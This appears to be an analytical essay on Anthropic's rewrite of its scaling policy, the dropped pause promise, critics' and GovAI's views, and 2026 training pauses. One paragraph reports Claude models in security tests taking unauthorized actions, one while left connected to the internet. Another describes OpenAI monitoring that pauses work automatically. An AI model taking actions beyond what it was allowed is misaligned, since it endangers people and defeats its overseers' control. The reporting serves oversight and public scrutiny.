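The broken promise troubled many critics more than the new policy did. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast, and that they had urged him to hold the company to it. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause, and had expected revisions to adjust the mitigations but keep the pause.

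Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that the company was responsible for this impression. But he was surprised to have seen so few specific examples of who had promised what, or of who had made important plans because of it. Hubinger defended the old text and thought its conditions for a pause were very clear. A critic replied that clear conditions mean little if the company can change them whenever it likes.

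The documents support part of each case. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and from October 2024 it had a broad escape clause, but it didn't use that clause. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while others moved ahead without strong mitigations, had "not yet arisen". It therefore removed the promise before the condition for escaping it had been met, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise had always depended on what rivals did.

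The old promise had some force even though it could be revised. A company that breaks a public rule, or rewrites it under pressure, damages its reputation, and the prospect of that damage gives it a reason to comply. But this only works while people take the rule seriously. Anthropic will probably find it harder to persuade anyone that its next promise is firm.

GovAI's two authors began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They still thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger that could have prompted governments to act, and they did not expect a worrying Risk Report to have the same effect. They were less concerned than some because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

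They compared three courses the company could have taken. It could have kept the promise and stopped, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They preferred the last course, because they thought it better to be honest about the constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

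That comparison leaves out some intermediate choices, as the authors partly recognized. Anthropic could have committed itself to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. It could also have kept a short, fixed pause that gave outsiders time to examine a dangerous model. GovAI was also concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

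Amodei's November essay, in which he announced the training delay, didn't satisfy every critic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads by example and others copy its precautions. Mowshowitz agrees that other companies do copy them, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. But he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. If so, spreading them isn't worth racing to superintelligence, because competitors also copy the racing.

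### Has anyone actually stopped?

Companies paused some of their work in 2026, but not because a model had reached a published threshold that required it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one such pause from late summer. During security tests, Claude models running without their normal cyber safeguards had taken unauthorized actions. In one case, an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped some training and moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual job.

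OpenAI also paused some training and releases. According to Fortune (2026), it introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This is closer to the tripwire that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012 than to a capability threshold, because the system's behavior triggers the pause, without an executive first weighing the competition. Axios noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

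A more direct test came on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock offering in which the company determined that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

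Under version 3.4, reaching this threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue its security research, keep extensive logs, assess its models and publish externally reviewed reports. The company must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. A clear lead is unlikely because the leading American companies are so close together.

Three weeks later Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had also held up some launches by pausing general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.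 More than 100 additional technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security work.

This has much of the form of an if-then commitment, since development waits until the mitigations are ready. Anthropic did it without waiting for its competitors to agree, which weakens its argument against slowing down alone, at least when the delay is a matter of weeks. But Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, and the company already knew what they would involve when it decided on them. Outsiders also have no published standard for judging in January whether the protections are good enough.

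Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside evaluators and a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, so that every company has to slow down together. He still considers stopping development "infeasible and undesirable". But in the same passage he says he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He makes no exception for rivals. The statement appears in a personal essay, and whether it applies depends only on what Anthropic believes.
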